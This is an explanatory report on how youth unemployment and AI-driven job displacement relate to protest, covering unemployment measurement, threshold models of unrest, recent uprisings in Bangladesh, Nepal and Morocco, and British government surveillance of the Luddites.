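# Youth unemployment, technological displacement and protest: how governments assess and manage the risk

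## What the risk is and why governments watch it

Technological displacement is the loss of jobs, or of openings for new workers, because machines or software do the work. When it leaves many people out of work at once, some may protest, and governments have long watched for that risk and tried to manage it. They worry most about young people, especially the educated, because unemployment is usually higher among the young than among older adults. Artificial intelligence (AI) has renewed attention to the subject because the clerical and administrative jobs in which many young people start are among the most exposed to it.

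The risk begins when a technology removes jobs or employers stop offering entry-level ones. Some of the people who lose out stay jobless, and some of them protest. The government detects the discontent, ideally before protests start, and responds with money, jobs, persuasion or force.

Each link can fail. New technology also creates work. In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) distinguish a "displacement effect", in which machines take over people's tasks, from a "reinstatement effect", in which new tasks appear that people do better. If new tasks appear quickly enough, demand for labour need not fall. New tasks had not appeared quickly enough in the United States, where Acemoglu and Restrepo attributed the slower job growth of the previous three decades to faster displacement, weaker reinstatement and sluggish productivity. People who lose a job may find another within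 weeks or return to study. Jobless people may stay away from protests because they blame themselves, fear the police or know nobody to organise with. A government may notice too late, or respond in a way that leads more people to protest.

Youth unemployment from any cause, not only technological displacement, can lead to protest. In Nepal in 2025, tens of thousands of young activists protested over unemployment and other issues, and the prime minister resigned, according to UN News' *After post-pandemic improvement, youth unemployment is rising again* (2026).

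### Who counts as jobless

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency, sets the standards that national statistical offices use to count the unemployed. In the ILO's *Indicator* entry for the unemployment rate, a person is unemployed only if they had no work in a short reference period such as a week, took steps to find work in the past four weeks or month, and could start now if someone offered them a job. The rate is then

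unemployed ÷ (employed + unemployed) × 100.

The youth unemployment rate is the share of the labour force that is unemployed, and the labour force excludes anyone who neither works nor looks for work. The rate can therefore fall when people give up searching, even if nobody has found a job. Under the guidelines behind the OECD indicator *Youth not in employment, education or training (NEET)*, one hour of paid work in the week is enough to count as employed.

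The youth unemployment rate is the percentage of the labour force aged 15 or 16 to 24 that is unemployed. Because many people that age are in school or university and outside the labour force, a youth rate of 20 per cent means that fewer than one in five young people are unemployed.

The NEET rate covers more people. It is the share of all young people who are not in employment, education or training, whether or not they are looking for work. The ILO's *SDG indicator metadata* (2024) warns that it combines two groups, the unemployed who are not studying and those outside both the labour force and education. The second group includes people who have given up looking, people with disabilities and people who keep house.

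The two measures can differ substantially. Suppose a town has 1,000 young people, of whom 350 work, 50 are jobless and looking for work (including 10 students), 450 study and do not want a job, and 150 neither work, study nor look for work. The youth unemployment rate is 50 out of 400, or 12.5 per cent. The NEET rate is 190 out of 1,000, or 19 per cent. If 20 of the jobless non-students give up looking, the unemployment rate falls to about 8 per cent but the NEET rate does not change.

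### Exposure is not displacement

Much of the public discussion of AI and jobs rests on measures of exposure, the share of a job's tasks that AI could do. To build one such measure, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, used the 18,796 pairs of occupation and task in O\*NET, the US government's database of what workers do. They had seven AI models judge whether a current AI system could at least halve the time each task takes at equal quality. A task scores 1 if a general-purpose system could do this by itself, one half if it would need extra software, deeper integration or the ability to interpret images, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's exposure is the average of these scores, weighted by the share of working time each task takes. A clerk who spends 40 per cent of the week on tasks that score 1, 40 per cent on tasks that score one half, and the rest on tasks that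 score 0 has an exposure of 0.6.

That score of 0.6 does not mean a 60 per cent chance of losing the job, and the three researchers say their index does not predict how much of an occupation firms will automate. The index also depends on a judgement, which no data can settle, about how much weight to give a task that AI could speed up only with software nobody has built yet. Mouchel and colleagues found that this choice determines whether their index counts more or fewer exposed workers than the leading 2023 benchmark.

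*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) points out that measures of exposure to AI do not establish whether a firm will adopt the technology, give it a particular task or dismiss anyone. If AI helps workers get more done, a firm may keep them all. *The Capability Ladder* (2026) therefore uses "displacement" only for the net fall in demand for labour after all these effects. For the risk of protest, though, gross job losses probably matter more than net losses, because a dismissed clerk gains little from a new job that goes to somebody else in another city.

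Displacement can also happen without dismissals. Fofanah (2026), in *Displacement Is Endogenous*, simulated a labour market in which AI systems apply for jobs alongside people. When AI cost 70 per cent of a human wage, unemployment rose by 4.1 percentage points. Layoffs accounted for somewhat more of the lost jobs than reduced hiring did, though most of the dismissed workers found work again. When AI cost the same as a person, firms dismissed nobody, but unemployment rose by 9.2 points, entirely because of reduced hiring. These simulated results depend heavily on assumptions such as how much more customers buy when prices fall, but there is a real precedent in industry. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) cites work by Dauth and colleagues on industrial robots, which found that much of the adjustment came through fewer young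 people entering manufacturing and less through immediate dismissals. A government that watches only for mass layoffs would miss this kind of loss.

### Why slow hiring reaches the young first

Young people are the first to feel a slowdown because they need a vacancy, whereas most older workers already have jobs and suffer no immediate harm when a firm merely stops recruiting. The St. Louis Fed, one of the regional banks of the US central bank, gives this explanation in *It's (Still) the Business Cycle*. Vacancies come from new posts and from people leaving old ones. Both decline in a downturn, when firms stop hiring and fewer people quit, according to economists Iscenko and Millet, whose work Axios describes in *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026).

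Using US survey data, Forsythe (2022) found that when a state's unemployment rate rises by five percentage points, the hiring rate for people with up to ten years of potential experience drops by 1.7 points from an average of 7.7, a fall of more than a fifth. For people with more experience, it drops by at most 0.18 points from an average of 2.6, or about 7 per cent.

Young people who do find jobs are at greater risk of losing them. Firms often lay off their newest employees first, and in many countries these are also the cheapest to dismiss, because notice periods and severance pay grow with years of service. *Young workers suffer longer from recessions* (2019) cites earlier studies which found that unemployment rises twice as fast in a recession among people aged 21 to 25 as among those aged 25 to 54. The effect on young workers' earnings can last a lifetime.

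The United States has recently had a slowdown in which firms neither hire nor fire much. Between April 2023 and December 2025, the employment rate of Americans aged 18 to 24 fell by more than two percentage points, with no comparable decline among workers aged 25 to 64, according to St. Louis Fed research reported by AACRAO, an association of university registrars. Most of the young people affected were still looking for work. Employers' requirements can prolong the search. Altiorem's *Global employment trends for youth 2026* (2026), a summary of the ILO's latest youth report, describes an "experience paradox" in which employers ask for experience even in entry-level roles, but applicants need such a role to gain it.

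### How many young people are out of work

In that report, published on 11 August 2026, the ILO estimates that 12.4 per cent of the world's young labour force, some 67 million people aged 15 to 24, was unemployed in 2025. It also estimates that 20 per cent of all young people, some 257 million, were not in employment, education or training (NEET). *Global employment stable but decent jobs in short supply* (Lennon, 2026) gives the ILO's projection of unemployment among people of all ages in 2026 as 4.9 per cent, or 186 million people. On these figures, more than a third of the world's unemployed are under 25.

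The world youth unemployment rate has barely moved since 2023, when it was 12.3 per cent, its lowest in two decades. Politis' *AI Threatens Entry-Level Jobs as Youth Unemployment Rises* reports that the ILO expects 12.3 per cent again in 2026 and 2027. The number of NEET young people rose by nine million in two years, though growth in the youth population accounts for roughly half of the increase. The ILO is worried by how widespread the deterioration is. Paul's (2026) *Global youth jobs in jeopardy as unemployment rises and middle-skilled work shrinks* reports that youth unemployment rose in 105 countries and fell in 58. Adults meanwhile did slightly better, and Kanth's (2026) *ILO* puts the youth rate at 3.4 times the adult rate.

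Regions differ far more than years do:

| Region | Youth unemployment rate, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Arab States | 26.2% |
| Northern Africa | 22.6% |
| Northern, Southern and Western Europe | 15% |
| World | 12.4% |
| Northern America | 9.8% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 8.4% |

In the Arab States and Northern Africa, about a third of all young people are also not in employment, education or training (NEET). Northern America's youth unemployment rate is below the world average but rose fast from 8.3 per cent in 2023. China counts unemployed young people by its own rules, and its official rate for urban 16-to-24-year-olds was 15.6 per cent in May 2026.

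Sub-Saharan Africa's unemployment rate is the lowest in the table and the most misleading. It is low because most young people there cannot afford to be without income, so they take whatever informal work they can find, usually with no contract or social protection. The ILO cautions that the unemployment rate means little where no safety net exists. A low rate also doesn't rule out unrest. DW's *Why the youth jobs crisis is becoming global* (2026) names Kenya among the countries where poor job prospects and a lack of economic opportunity drove young people to protest in 2025.

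The NEET total is also a poor count of potential protesters, for the opposite reason. Since only 67 million young people are unemployed, at least 190 million of the 257 million must be neither working nor looking for work. More than two thirds of NEET young people are women, many of whom stay at home to do unpaid care work.

### Protest, strike, riot and revolution

Terms for unrest need to be defined as carefully as terms for joblessness. ACLED, an organisation that logs political violence and demonstrations around the world, defines a protest as an in-person public gathering of three or more people who use no violence, even if the police or others use violence against them. If participants fight, throw rocks, destroy property, or block a road with barricades or burning tyres, ACLED records a riot.

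The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) defines a strike as a temporary stoppage of work by a group of employees to express a grievance or enforce a demand. ACLED does not count strikes as protests unless a demonstration goes with them. The distinction between strikes and protests matters for displacement because only people with jobs can strike. Workers who fear dismissal can stop work, but graduates who have never found a job have to apply pressure in the street, online or at the ballot box. Chinese officials use one term, "mass incident", for collective protests, strikes, sit-ins and riots.

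Revolution is much rarer, and scholars disagree about how to define it. Beck reviews the main definitions in *Revolutions Against the State*. The most influential, by the sociologist Theda Skocpol, requires a "rapid, basic transformation of a society's state and class structures", carried out partly by revolts from below. Charles Tilly's looser idea of a "revolutionary situation" requires only that two or more blocs make effective and incompatible claims to control the state. Beck adds that the blocs must hold rival visions of the political or social order, which distinguishes a revolution from a coup. By Skocpol's standard, the fall of a prime minister after street protests is not in itself a revolution, since the state and class structure can survive it unchanged.

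### Why governments worry

Governments that voters cannot remove treat unemployment as a security question because mass protest is one of the few ways ordinary people can threaten their hold on power. An elected leader who loses public confidence usually loses an election and may later return to office. An authoritarian ruler who falls may face exile or prison, and so has reason to act against small signs of trouble that an elected leader could ignore. Many such rulers also justify their position by pointing to jobs and rising incomes. A crowd of unemployed graduates is visible evidence that they have not delivered, and may prompt people who had kept their complaints to themselves to join in. Elected governments tend to worry about lost votes, the cost of benefits, rioting and a slower loss of trust. Gilbert Houngbo, the ILO's director-general, made this kind of argument in remarks quoted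 in HCAMag's *Global youth unemployment rises amid AI disruption*, saying that countries which shut young people out of good jobs lose "talent, productivity and social cohesion". Mass protest can still threaten elected leaders, and the Nepali prime minister who resigned in 2025 led an elected government.

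## When unemployment leads to protest, and when it does not

Youth unemployment can stay high for decades, whereas mass protest usually starts suddenly and lasts for weeks or months, so the unemployment rate alone cannot explain when people protest. Social scientists have proposed several other factors: disappointed expectations, having no wages to lose, free time, friends who are also protesting, and less fear of punishment as crowds grow.

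### The decision to join

All of these fit into a simple comparison of benefits and costs. A person joins a protest if

G + S > W + p × C.

G is the person's grievance, measured by how much they value expressing their anger. S is the social reward for taking part, such as the company of friends or the respect of classmates. W is the wages the person gives up by spending the day protesting, or the value of whatever else they would have done with the time. p is the chance of punishment, and C is the harm the punishment would do them, such as a fine, an injury, time in prison, or a police record that rules out a government job.

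The gains from a successful protest give each person little reason to join, because one extra person seldom decides whether a government falls, and people who stay at home enjoy any reforms as much as those who marched. Many people may therefore want a protest to succeed but leave the protesting to others.

Suppose a clerk who earns $60 a day values the chance to express anger at $50 and the company of friends at $20. The police arrest 50 people in a crowd of 1,000, so the chance of arrest is one in 20. If an arrest would cost the clerk the equivalent of $1,000, the expected punishment is $50. Joining the protest is worth $70 but costs $110 in lost pay and expected punishment, so the clerk goes to work. If the clerk loses the job, the cost falls to $50 and joining becomes worthwhile. But if unemployment also leaves the clerk ashamed and out of touch with former colleagues, the value of expressing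 anger may fall to $20 and that of company to $5, which together are less than the expected punishment. Nobody can measure these quantities in dollars, but the example illustrates how losing a job could make some people more likely to protest and others less likely.

Grievance depends on what people expected as well as on how little they have. An Economic Research Forum commentary attributes the Arab uprisings to frustration at the gap between expectation and reality rather than to hardship itself. Political scientists call this relative deprivation. *Economic Grievances and Political Protest* (Kurer, Häusermann and colleagues, 2018) recounts that the idea fell out of fashion because researchers found no direct link between deprivation and protest, and that it came back after the 2008 financial crisis. Whom people blame also matters. Kurer and colleagues argue that jobless people who see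 many others in the same position are less likely to blame themselves and more likely to expect the government to act.

The condition should include free time as well as wages, because people without work or classes give up little by spending a day protesting. Students often have as much free time as the unemployed, and they see one another every day. This contact raises the social reward of protesting and means that someone is there to ask them to take part. Verba, Schlozman and Brady, whose work Kurer and colleagues cite, gave three reasons why people stay out of politics: they can't, they don't want to, or nobody asked. People who lose their jobs also lose the colleagues, and perhaps the union, who would have asked them.

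### Why one unemployment rate can bring calm or upheaval

A rioter's chance of punishment falls as the riot grows, because the police can arrest only so many people. Granovetter (1978) built a theory on this point in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*. He defines a person's threshold as the proportion of the group who must join before that person does, which is the point at which the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks.

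The participation condition determines how large a crowd must be before a person joins it. If the police can arrest 50 people however large the crowd, each protester's chance of arrest is 50 divided by the size of the crowd. The jobless clerk in the example above will then join any crowd larger than about 714. While employed, the same clerk would have joined only a crowd larger than 5,000. A jobless clerk who feels ashamed and isolated will join only a crowd larger than 2,000.

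Granovetter imagines 100 people in a square whose thresholds for joining a riot run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 will riot alone, and breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 sees one rioter and joins. That makes two rioters, enough for the person with threshold 2 to join, and this continues until all 100 are rioting.

If someone with a threshold of 2 takes the place of the person whose threshold is 1, the same window breaks, but nobody is willing to be the second rioter and the riot ends with one participant. The two crowds differ only by one step in one person's threshold, but Granovetter remarks that newspapers would describe the first as a mob of radicals and the second as solid citizens with a lone troublemaker among them.

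In general, if r(t) is the share of the crowd rioting at time t, and F(x) is the share whose thresholds are x or lower, meaning they will join once a share x of the crowd is rioting, then r(t + 1) = F[r(t)]. The riot stops growing when F(r) = r. Suppose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25 per cent, a case Granovetter also considers. If the standard deviation, a measure of how much thresholds vary, is 12 points, the riot stops growing at about 4 per cent of the crowd. If it is 13 points, the riot spreads to practically everyone, although the average threshold is the same.

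An unemployment rate is an average, so it doesn't show how willingness to protest varies from person to person. Two cities may have the same youth unemployment rate and the same average level of anger, but only one may have enough people willing to join a protest while it is still small. A small event at the right moment, such as a video of a beating or a day off for students, can also make a few more people willing to join.

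Granovetter did not try to explain where thresholds come from. Nobody can observe them beforehand, and people may not know their own until they see a crowd. This makes the model more useful for understanding why protests come as a surprise than for predicting them.

### Schooling without suitable jobs

Much of the evidence on educated people without good work comes from the economists Filipe Campante and Davin Chor. Their paper *Why was the Arab World Poised for Revolution* starts from the well-established finding that people with more schooling are more active in politics. They argue that the skills people gain at school are useful both at work and in politics. When employers pay well for those skills, people give up more earnings by spending time on politics. When employers pay badly or do not hire, educated people lose less by using their skills in politics instead. The effect should be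 strongest for activities that take time and effort, such as demonstrations, and weaker for voting.

The Arab countries fitted this description before the uprisings of 2010 and 2011. Of the 20 countries where average years of schooling rose most between 1980 and 2010, eight belonged to the Arab League, including Tunisia, Egypt and Libya. Tunisia, Egypt and Yemen also had above-median unemployment in the late 2000s. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates made large gains in schooling too, but had plenty of jobs and no mass protests. Both are also rich oil and gas producers that can afford generous public spending, so jobs may not be the only reason for this.

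Campante and Chor then used the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their attitudes and political activity. People with at least some secondary education were more willing to attend a lawful demonstration in countries where schooling had expanded fast, but only where unemployment was also high. They found no such clear pattern for voting. They had usable answers from only 40 countries.

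In April 2011, shortly after President Hosni Mubarak resigned, the International Republican Institute polled Egyptians, and 28 per cent of respondents said they had taken part in the protests. Of these, 64 per cent gave low living standards or lack of jobs as their main reason, while 19 per cent named a lack of democracy and political reform. The poll combined living standards and jobs in one answer, so it does not show how many of the 64 per cent were protesting about jobs.

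Age mattered less in the Arab Spring than its usual description as a youth revolt suggests. The share of 15-to-24-year-olds in the adult population fell between 1980 and 2010 in Tunisia, Jordan, Algeria and Morocco. The 25-to-39 age group, by contrast, had grown in every country with a major uprising. A government that watches only the official youth unemployment rate, which usually covers people only up to age 24, would miss most of this group.

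Campante and Chor studied changes of national leader across countries between 1990 and 2009. Leaders changed more often where unemployment was high, and more often still where schooling had also risen quickly. A rise of about six percentage points in unemployment went with an increase of roughly 36 per cent in the probability of a change, though they advise against relying on the exact figure. These changes include ordinary election defeats. Campante and Chor think elections may explain why unemployed graduates bring down governments peacefully in some countries and through uprisings in others. Of the 19 countries outside the Middle East with high unemployment and fast-rising schooling, 13 changed their leader between 2005 and 2009. Only two of the eight Middle Eastern countries did, and one of those was Iraq, which was under foreign occupation.

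On this basis, Campante and Chor wrote that they would not be shocked by instability in the near future in Kazakhstan, which had high unemployment, fast-rising schooling and very little democracy. About a decade later, in January 2022, a rise in fuel prices set off nationwide protests there in which more than 200 people died. Campante and Chor also thought China might face more political instability if its economy did not create enough jobs for graduates, but no upheaval on that scale has followed there. These forecasts are hard to judge because they gave no dates, and Campante and Chor themselves doubt that revolutions are predictable even where conditions favour them.

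*The People Want the Fall of the Regime*, a later study by Campante and Chor (2014), examines individuals, using survey answers from more than 190,000 people in 84 countries. They used education, age, sex, marital status and number of children to predict each person's place on a ten-step scale of income in their country. They then compared this with the person's actual place to see who was earning less than similar people. Education made people more likely to protest, and the effect was stronger among those whose income fell short of the prediction. This held for demonstrations, boycotts, unofficial strikes and the occupation of buildings, but not for signing petitions or discussing politics.

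Campante and Chor found that a drop in income raises protest activity more among university graduates than among people who never finished primary school, but the difference is modest. For a drop of about two steps on the income scale, it was about 5 per cent of a standard deviation in their basic model and about 20 per cent in a model with more controls. As a check, they shuffled the income gaps at random among people in the same survey 500 times, and found a significant result of the same kind no more than 3.4 per cent of the time.

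The result also held when Campante and Chor took people's stated dissatisfaction into account, so anger is probably not the whole explanation, and how little people give up by protesting matters as well. But each survey questioned people only once, so the study cannot prove that low income caused anyone to protest. For example, people who care a great deal about politics may choose careers that pay badly. Controlling for political leaning and religiosity did not remove the pattern, but Campante and Chor accept that other explanations of this kind remain possible. They also measured income rather than unemployment, so a graduate who drives a taxi counts as much in their results as one who has no work.

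### Sudden losses and lasting hardship

Researchers studying Europe disagreed for years about whether hardship makes people more or less likely to protest. Kurer and colleagues think it can do both, because a recent loss leads people to protest while lasting disadvantage discourages them.

One study linked more than 200,000 survey answers from 28 European countries between 2006 and 2012 to the unemployment rate in each person's occupational group. It measured lasting disadvantage by comparing that rate with the national average, and recent loss by comparing it with the group's rate a year earlier. Unemployment among Spanish production workers in 2012 was 33.1 per cent, 12 points above the Spanish average and more than six points higher than a year earlier. Among large employers and professionals such as lawyers, it was 9.3 per cent, far below the average but three points higher than a year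 earlier.

Kurer and colleagues found that people in groups with persistently high unemployment were less likely to have protested in the previous year, while people in groups whose unemployment had just risen were more likely to have done so. They counted demonstrating, signing a petition, boycotting a product and wearing a campaign badge as protest. They measured the risk of unemployment in each person's line of work, not whether that person had lost a job. This risk also affects people who are still employed, which may help to explain why people with jobs protest to keep them, as English machine breakers did in the 1810s and Chinese strikers did when export growth slowed.

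Lasting disadvantage did not always deter people from protesting. Kurer and colleagues also collected reports of protests from ten international news agencies. Where these reports had increased over the past year, people in hard-pressed occupations were no less likely than others to take part. The threshold model predicts this, because visible protests, like organisers, lower the risk of joining and make the complaint look legitimate.

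Kriesi, Wang and colleagues studied 30 European countries in *Economic Grievances, Political Grievances, and Protest* (2020) and found that protest over economic issues was strongest when economic hardship and dissatisfaction with the political system grew together.

### Large young populations

Other research looks at the relative size of a country's young population. A "youth bulge" is an unusually large young generation, which the political scientist Henrik Urdal measures as the share of 15-to-24-year-olds among everyone aged 15 or over. There are reasons to expect unrest on both sides of the participation condition. When many young people enter the labour market together, more of them fail to find work and feel aggrieved, and those who do find it earn less and so have less to lose.

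Urdal (2012), in *A Clash of Generations*, reports that between 1950 and 2000 each additional percentage point in young people's share of the adult population raised the risk of an outbreak of armed conflict by more than 4 per cent. In 2000, young people made up about 15 per cent of adults in most rich countries and 35 per cent or more in 44 developing countries. Because the increases compound, a 20-point difference makes the risk about 150 per cent higher.

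Armed conflict in these figures means fighting that kills at least 25 people a year in battle, so events such as student marches are not counted. Urdal reports similar effects on riots and demonstrations, but work on cities does not support this. Urdal and Hoelscher studied 55 large cities in Asia and sub-Saharan Africa from 1960 to 2006, using records of events that ranged from strikes and demonstrations to armed attacks. Cities with many young men generally had no more disorder, violent or peaceful, than others. Urdal adds that they lacked good figures on how far young people in each city were shut out of work, so they could have missed a link through jobs.

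There is also little evidence that joblessness makes a youth bulge more dangerous. Neither long-term economic decline nor rapid growth in higher education increased its effect on armed conflict. A Wilson Center summary of Urdal's 2006 results likewise lists neither economic growth nor university expansion as making a significant difference to riots and violent demonstrations. Barakat and Urdal used education data for 120 countries and found that large numbers of young men raised the risk of conflict mainly where few had been to secondary school. They found no sign that a surplus of educated youth raised the risk.

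This need not contradict Campante and Chor, who study protest rather than civil war. Rebel armies recruit most easily among poor young men with few other ways to earn a living. Demonstrations take less commitment and draw on people who follow politics and know how to organise. More schooling could well reduce the danger of civil war and increase the number of marches.

The basic finding on youth bulges is disputed. Two leading studies of civil war found no effect, but Urdal attributes this to their measuring young people as a share of the whole population, including children, which makes the bulge look smaller in countries with high birth rates. Weber (2019), in *Age structure and political violence*, called the evidence inconclusive and retested the claim in 183 countries between 1996 and 2015. Within countries, deaths from terrorism and internal conflict generally rose and fell with the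 youth share. Weber counted deaths, not protests, so the result does little to show whether a larger youth share leads to more demonstrations.

### Why many jobless people withdraw

In the early 1930s the social psychologist Marie Jahoda and colleagues studied Marienthal, an Austrian village where the factory that employed most residents had closed. They found resignation rather than the anger they had expected. People read less, went to fewer clubs and lost interest in politics. Later research has often found the same.

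Azzollini (2023), in *Doubly disadvantaged*, followed people in Britain through household surveys from 1991 to 2020 and compared how often they voted with and without an experience of unemployment. On average, unemployment reduced voting by about 5 per cent of a standard deviation. The reduction was 21 per cent at age 20 and small or absent after 35. The first spell of unemployment had the largest effect, which lasted up to five years for people under 35.

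Azzollini reviews several reasons for this. Jobless people have less money and fewer chances to practise the discussion and organising skills that people learn at work. They may no longer feel they belong to a trade or a class with shared interests. Coping with their own problems takes up their attention, and shame makes them avoid friends who are doing better. In the participation condition, these are reductions in G and S. Lost wages cannot explain much of the difference, because voting takes so little time.

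Research in other countries points to the same early damage. Emmenegger and colleagues, in *Off to a bad start*, found that in Germany unemployment slows the growth of political interest in early adulthood but has no effect later in life. Munoz and Galais, in *Unemployment and Political Apathy*, followed Spaniards from 2010 to 2012, during the country's jobs crisis, and found that political interest and participation declined after some time out of work. The delay fits the European finding that recent losses mobilise people but lasting ones do not. In Switzerland, according to *Social Trust and the Scars of (Youth) Unemployment*, unemployment in youth permanently lowers people's trust in others, and the loss grows with each further spell. Mistrust probably makes people less willing to join strangers in a risky protest, although it could also increase anger at the authorities.

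Norwegian evidence contradicts much of this. Using monthly labour-market data, Grøtting found that being out of work raised turnout, most of all among people who were unemployed in the month of the election. Among young people, past unemployment still affected turnout two years later. Norway's generous unemployment benefits may explain why its results differ, because they reduce the money worries, and perhaps some of the shame, that discourage jobless people in other countries from voting.

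Most of these studies measure voting or political interest, and someone who has given up on elections may still join a riot. Even so, they make it doubtful that the long-term unemployed would be the first to protest. Students and people who have recently lost work, or expect to, are more likely to do so.

### Bangladesh, Nepal and Morocco

Young people led mass protests in Bangladesh in 2024 and in Nepal and Morocco in 2025, but a rise in unemployment did not trigger any of these protests.

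On 5 June 2024 Bangladesh's High Court restored a quota that reserved 30 per cent of public service posts for descendants of people who had fought in the war of independence. *Human Rights Violations and Abuses related to the Protests* (2025), which reports an investigation by the UN human rights office (OHCHR), names the ruling as the immediate trigger of the protests. Government jobs are among the most secure and sought-after in the country, and the ruling closed off a large share of the posts that many students were studying to get. In the European data, sudden setbacks of this kind are associated with more protest. Few of the students who started the protests would have been counted as unemployed, because they had not yet entered the labour market. They had free time and shared campuses with thousands of others who had the same complaint.

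The protests soon became about more than the quota. According to OHCHR, deeper anger at corrupt government and growing inequality brought in people of many backgrounds. In mid-July armed supporters of the ruling Awami League attacked students, and the police broke up a large protest at Dhaka University. Student leaders then called for a complete shutdown of Dhaka and other cities, and the main opposition parties backed them. On 21 July the Supreme Court cut the share reserved for fighters' families to 5 per cent. Mass protests still resumed at the beginning of August, which suggests that the quota was not the only grievance. On 5 August Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina left the country.

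Repression deterred some people from protesting and drew others in. OHCHR estimates that as many as 1,400 people died, most of them shot by the security forces, and it counted more than 11,700 arrests. UN Geneva's *Bangladesh protests probe reveals top leaders led brutal repression* (2025) gives the police's own figure of 44 officers killed. Under the participation condition, the risk of being shot should, by itself, have kept nearly everyone at home. The protests did ebb in late July, during a curfew and mass arrests. But the killings also gave people who cared little about quotas a reason to join, and OHCHR concluded that violence had failed to suppress the movement. The risk then fell sharply. On 3 August junior officers told the army chief that they did not want to shoot at protesters, and when crowds marched on Dhaka two days later the army and the border guards largely let them pass,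 although the police still killed many.

Nepal's uprising began after the government blocked 26 social media platforms on 4 September 2025, including Facebook and YouTube, that had not registered with the authorities. Young Nepalis had been sharing posts about the luxurious lives of politicians' children, whom they called "nepo kids", and many saw the ban as an attempt to silence them. On 8 September police fired on demonstrators and 19 people died. The government lifted the ban that night, but the next day crowds set fire to the parliament building and Prime Minister K. P. Sharma Oli resigned.

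The Nepali protesters also complained about unemployment, and the posts about rich politicians' families reached young people who often have to go abroad to find work. Urdal suggests that emigration can reduce the risk of unrest in countries with many young people, but hundreds of thousands of Nepalis leave for foreign jobs every year, and this did not prevent an uprising. Unemployment had changed slowly, while the ban gave millions of people the same new grievance on the same day, and the shootings gave them a much worse one four days later.

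Morocco's protests began on 27 September 2025, after eight women died following caesarean sections at a public hospital in Agadir. An online group called GenZ 212, after the country's dialling code, used the chat platform Discord to call demonstrations in several cities. The protesters contrasted failing hospitals and schools with the stadiums Morocco was building for the 2030 football World Cup. They also complained about unemployment, which was roughly 36 per cent in the labour force aged 15 to 24. Campante and Chor had earlier found that Morocco was among the countries where people with a secondary education fell furthest short of the income their schooling would predict.

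Neither problem was new in 2025, and the protesters' main demands concerned health and education. Police shot three people dead near Agadir on 1 October, far fewer than died in Nepal on a single day. Many protesters wanted the government to resign, but they appealed to the king and did not challenge his position. The demonstrations shrank during October as the authorities promised to spend more on hospitals and schools, and the prime minister stayed in office.

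## Unrest after earlier labour-saving technology

In early nineteenth-century England, workers who lost out to machines attacked them in two large waves, by the Luddites from 1811 and in the name of "Captain Swing" from 1830. Magistrates, spies, courts and newspapers recorded both waves in enough detail for historians and economists to work out why people rioted and how ministers judged the danger. Industrial robots have displaced workers more recently, and the clearest political effects have been in elections.

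### What the Luddites broke and why

The Luddites were textile workers who took their name from an invented leader, Ned Ludd. Their attacks on machinery began at Arnold in Nottinghamshire in March 1811 and reached Yorkshire and Lancashire in early 1812. Nottinghamshire knitters broke wide stocking frames, Yorkshire cloth finishers broke shearing frames, and Lancashire crowds destroyed power looms.

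Machinery was only part of the cause of the unrest. *The Home Office and Public Disturbance, c.1800-1832* (Bend, 2018) describes a slump that followed government orders of 1807, which in effect closed American markets to British goods. Poor harvests in 1810 and 1811 then raised the price of food and left people with less to spend on cloth. Workers had petitioned unsuccessfully for relief and for a tax on frames.

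The National Archives' *Why did the Luddites protest?* includes a February 1812 letter on the causes of the frame breaking by Robert Baker, a London magistrate whom the government had sent to Nottingham. Before the attacks began, he wrote, a fifth of the knitters in many places had no work. Some hosiers, the merchants who gave out knitting, used this to pay reduced rates and then undersold hosiers who paid the usual price. The frame breakers mainly attacked frames belonging to the underpayers, along with the wide frames that made the work quicker. They seldom took other property, and once returned some cloth that one of them had taken. Not every attack fits this account. In January 1812 masked men smashed five frames in George Ball's workshop near Nottingham, although his workers certified that they had no complaint about their pay.

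Unemployment angered people who still had jobs because it pushed down their wages. The European surveys described earlier are consistent with this, since protest rose in occupations where the risk of unemployment had just increased.

In Yorkshire the attacks became more violent. One night in March 1812, at least 30 men with blackened or disguised faces entered a cloth finisher's house at Linthwaite and broke ten pairs of shears and a brushing machine. They threatened to blow up the house if they found machinery there again. In April a crowd attacked William Cartwright's mill at Rawfolds, where two of the attackers died, and later that month Luddites murdered another manufacturer, William Horsfall.

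### How the government watched the machine breakers

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, had no national police force and relied on letters from local magistrates for information. The home secretary, Richard Ryder, said he first heard of the riots on 14 November 1811, eight months after the attack at Arnold. Within four weeks he had sent 900 cavalry and 1,000 infantry to Nottingham. The force eventually grew to 12,000, more than Wellington took to fight Napoleon's forces in the Peninsular War in 1808 (Frey, Berger and Chen, *Political machinery*, 2018).

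Soldiers were of little use against masked men who attacked isolated workshops at night and went home before anyone raised the alarm, so ministers tried to find out who they were. In December 1811 they offered a pardon and £50 to accomplices who informed. They gave Baker and another London magistrate, Nathaniel Conant, a list of knitters who had been active in a trade dispute in 1808, and money to buy information. The Post Office opened and copied suspects' letters, then resealed them and sent them on so that the writers would keep incriminating themselves. Ryder and his successor, Viscount Sidmouth, issued 28 warrants to open letters in 1812, more than in any other year between 1800 and 1832.

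Spies and informers supplied most of the important intelligence, usually through a local magistrate who paid them and recovered the money from London. Ralph Fletcher, a magistrate in Bolton, ran spies in this way for at least 25 years. The Home Office advised magistrates not to pay informers until they had proved their worth. Bend argues that this encouraged exaggeration, because an informer with nothing alarming to report might earn nothing. Such evidence could also fail in court. In August 1812 prosecutors tried 38 men for administering an illegal oath, on the evidence of a single paid informer, and the jury acquitted them all.

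Ministers disagreed about the danger. Ryder told parliament in February 1812 that the riots came from a dispute between masters and workers, made worse by high food prices and falling wages. He dismissed a report, passed on by Manchester magistrates, that a general rising was planned for 1 May. Sidmouth, who replaced him in June, believed that people with other aims were stirring up the rioters. In July a secret committee of parliament read letters that Sidmouth had selected, many full of unconfirmed rumour. It concluded that the Luddites had secret signs, binding oaths, stolen arms and wealthy backers in London and Ireland.

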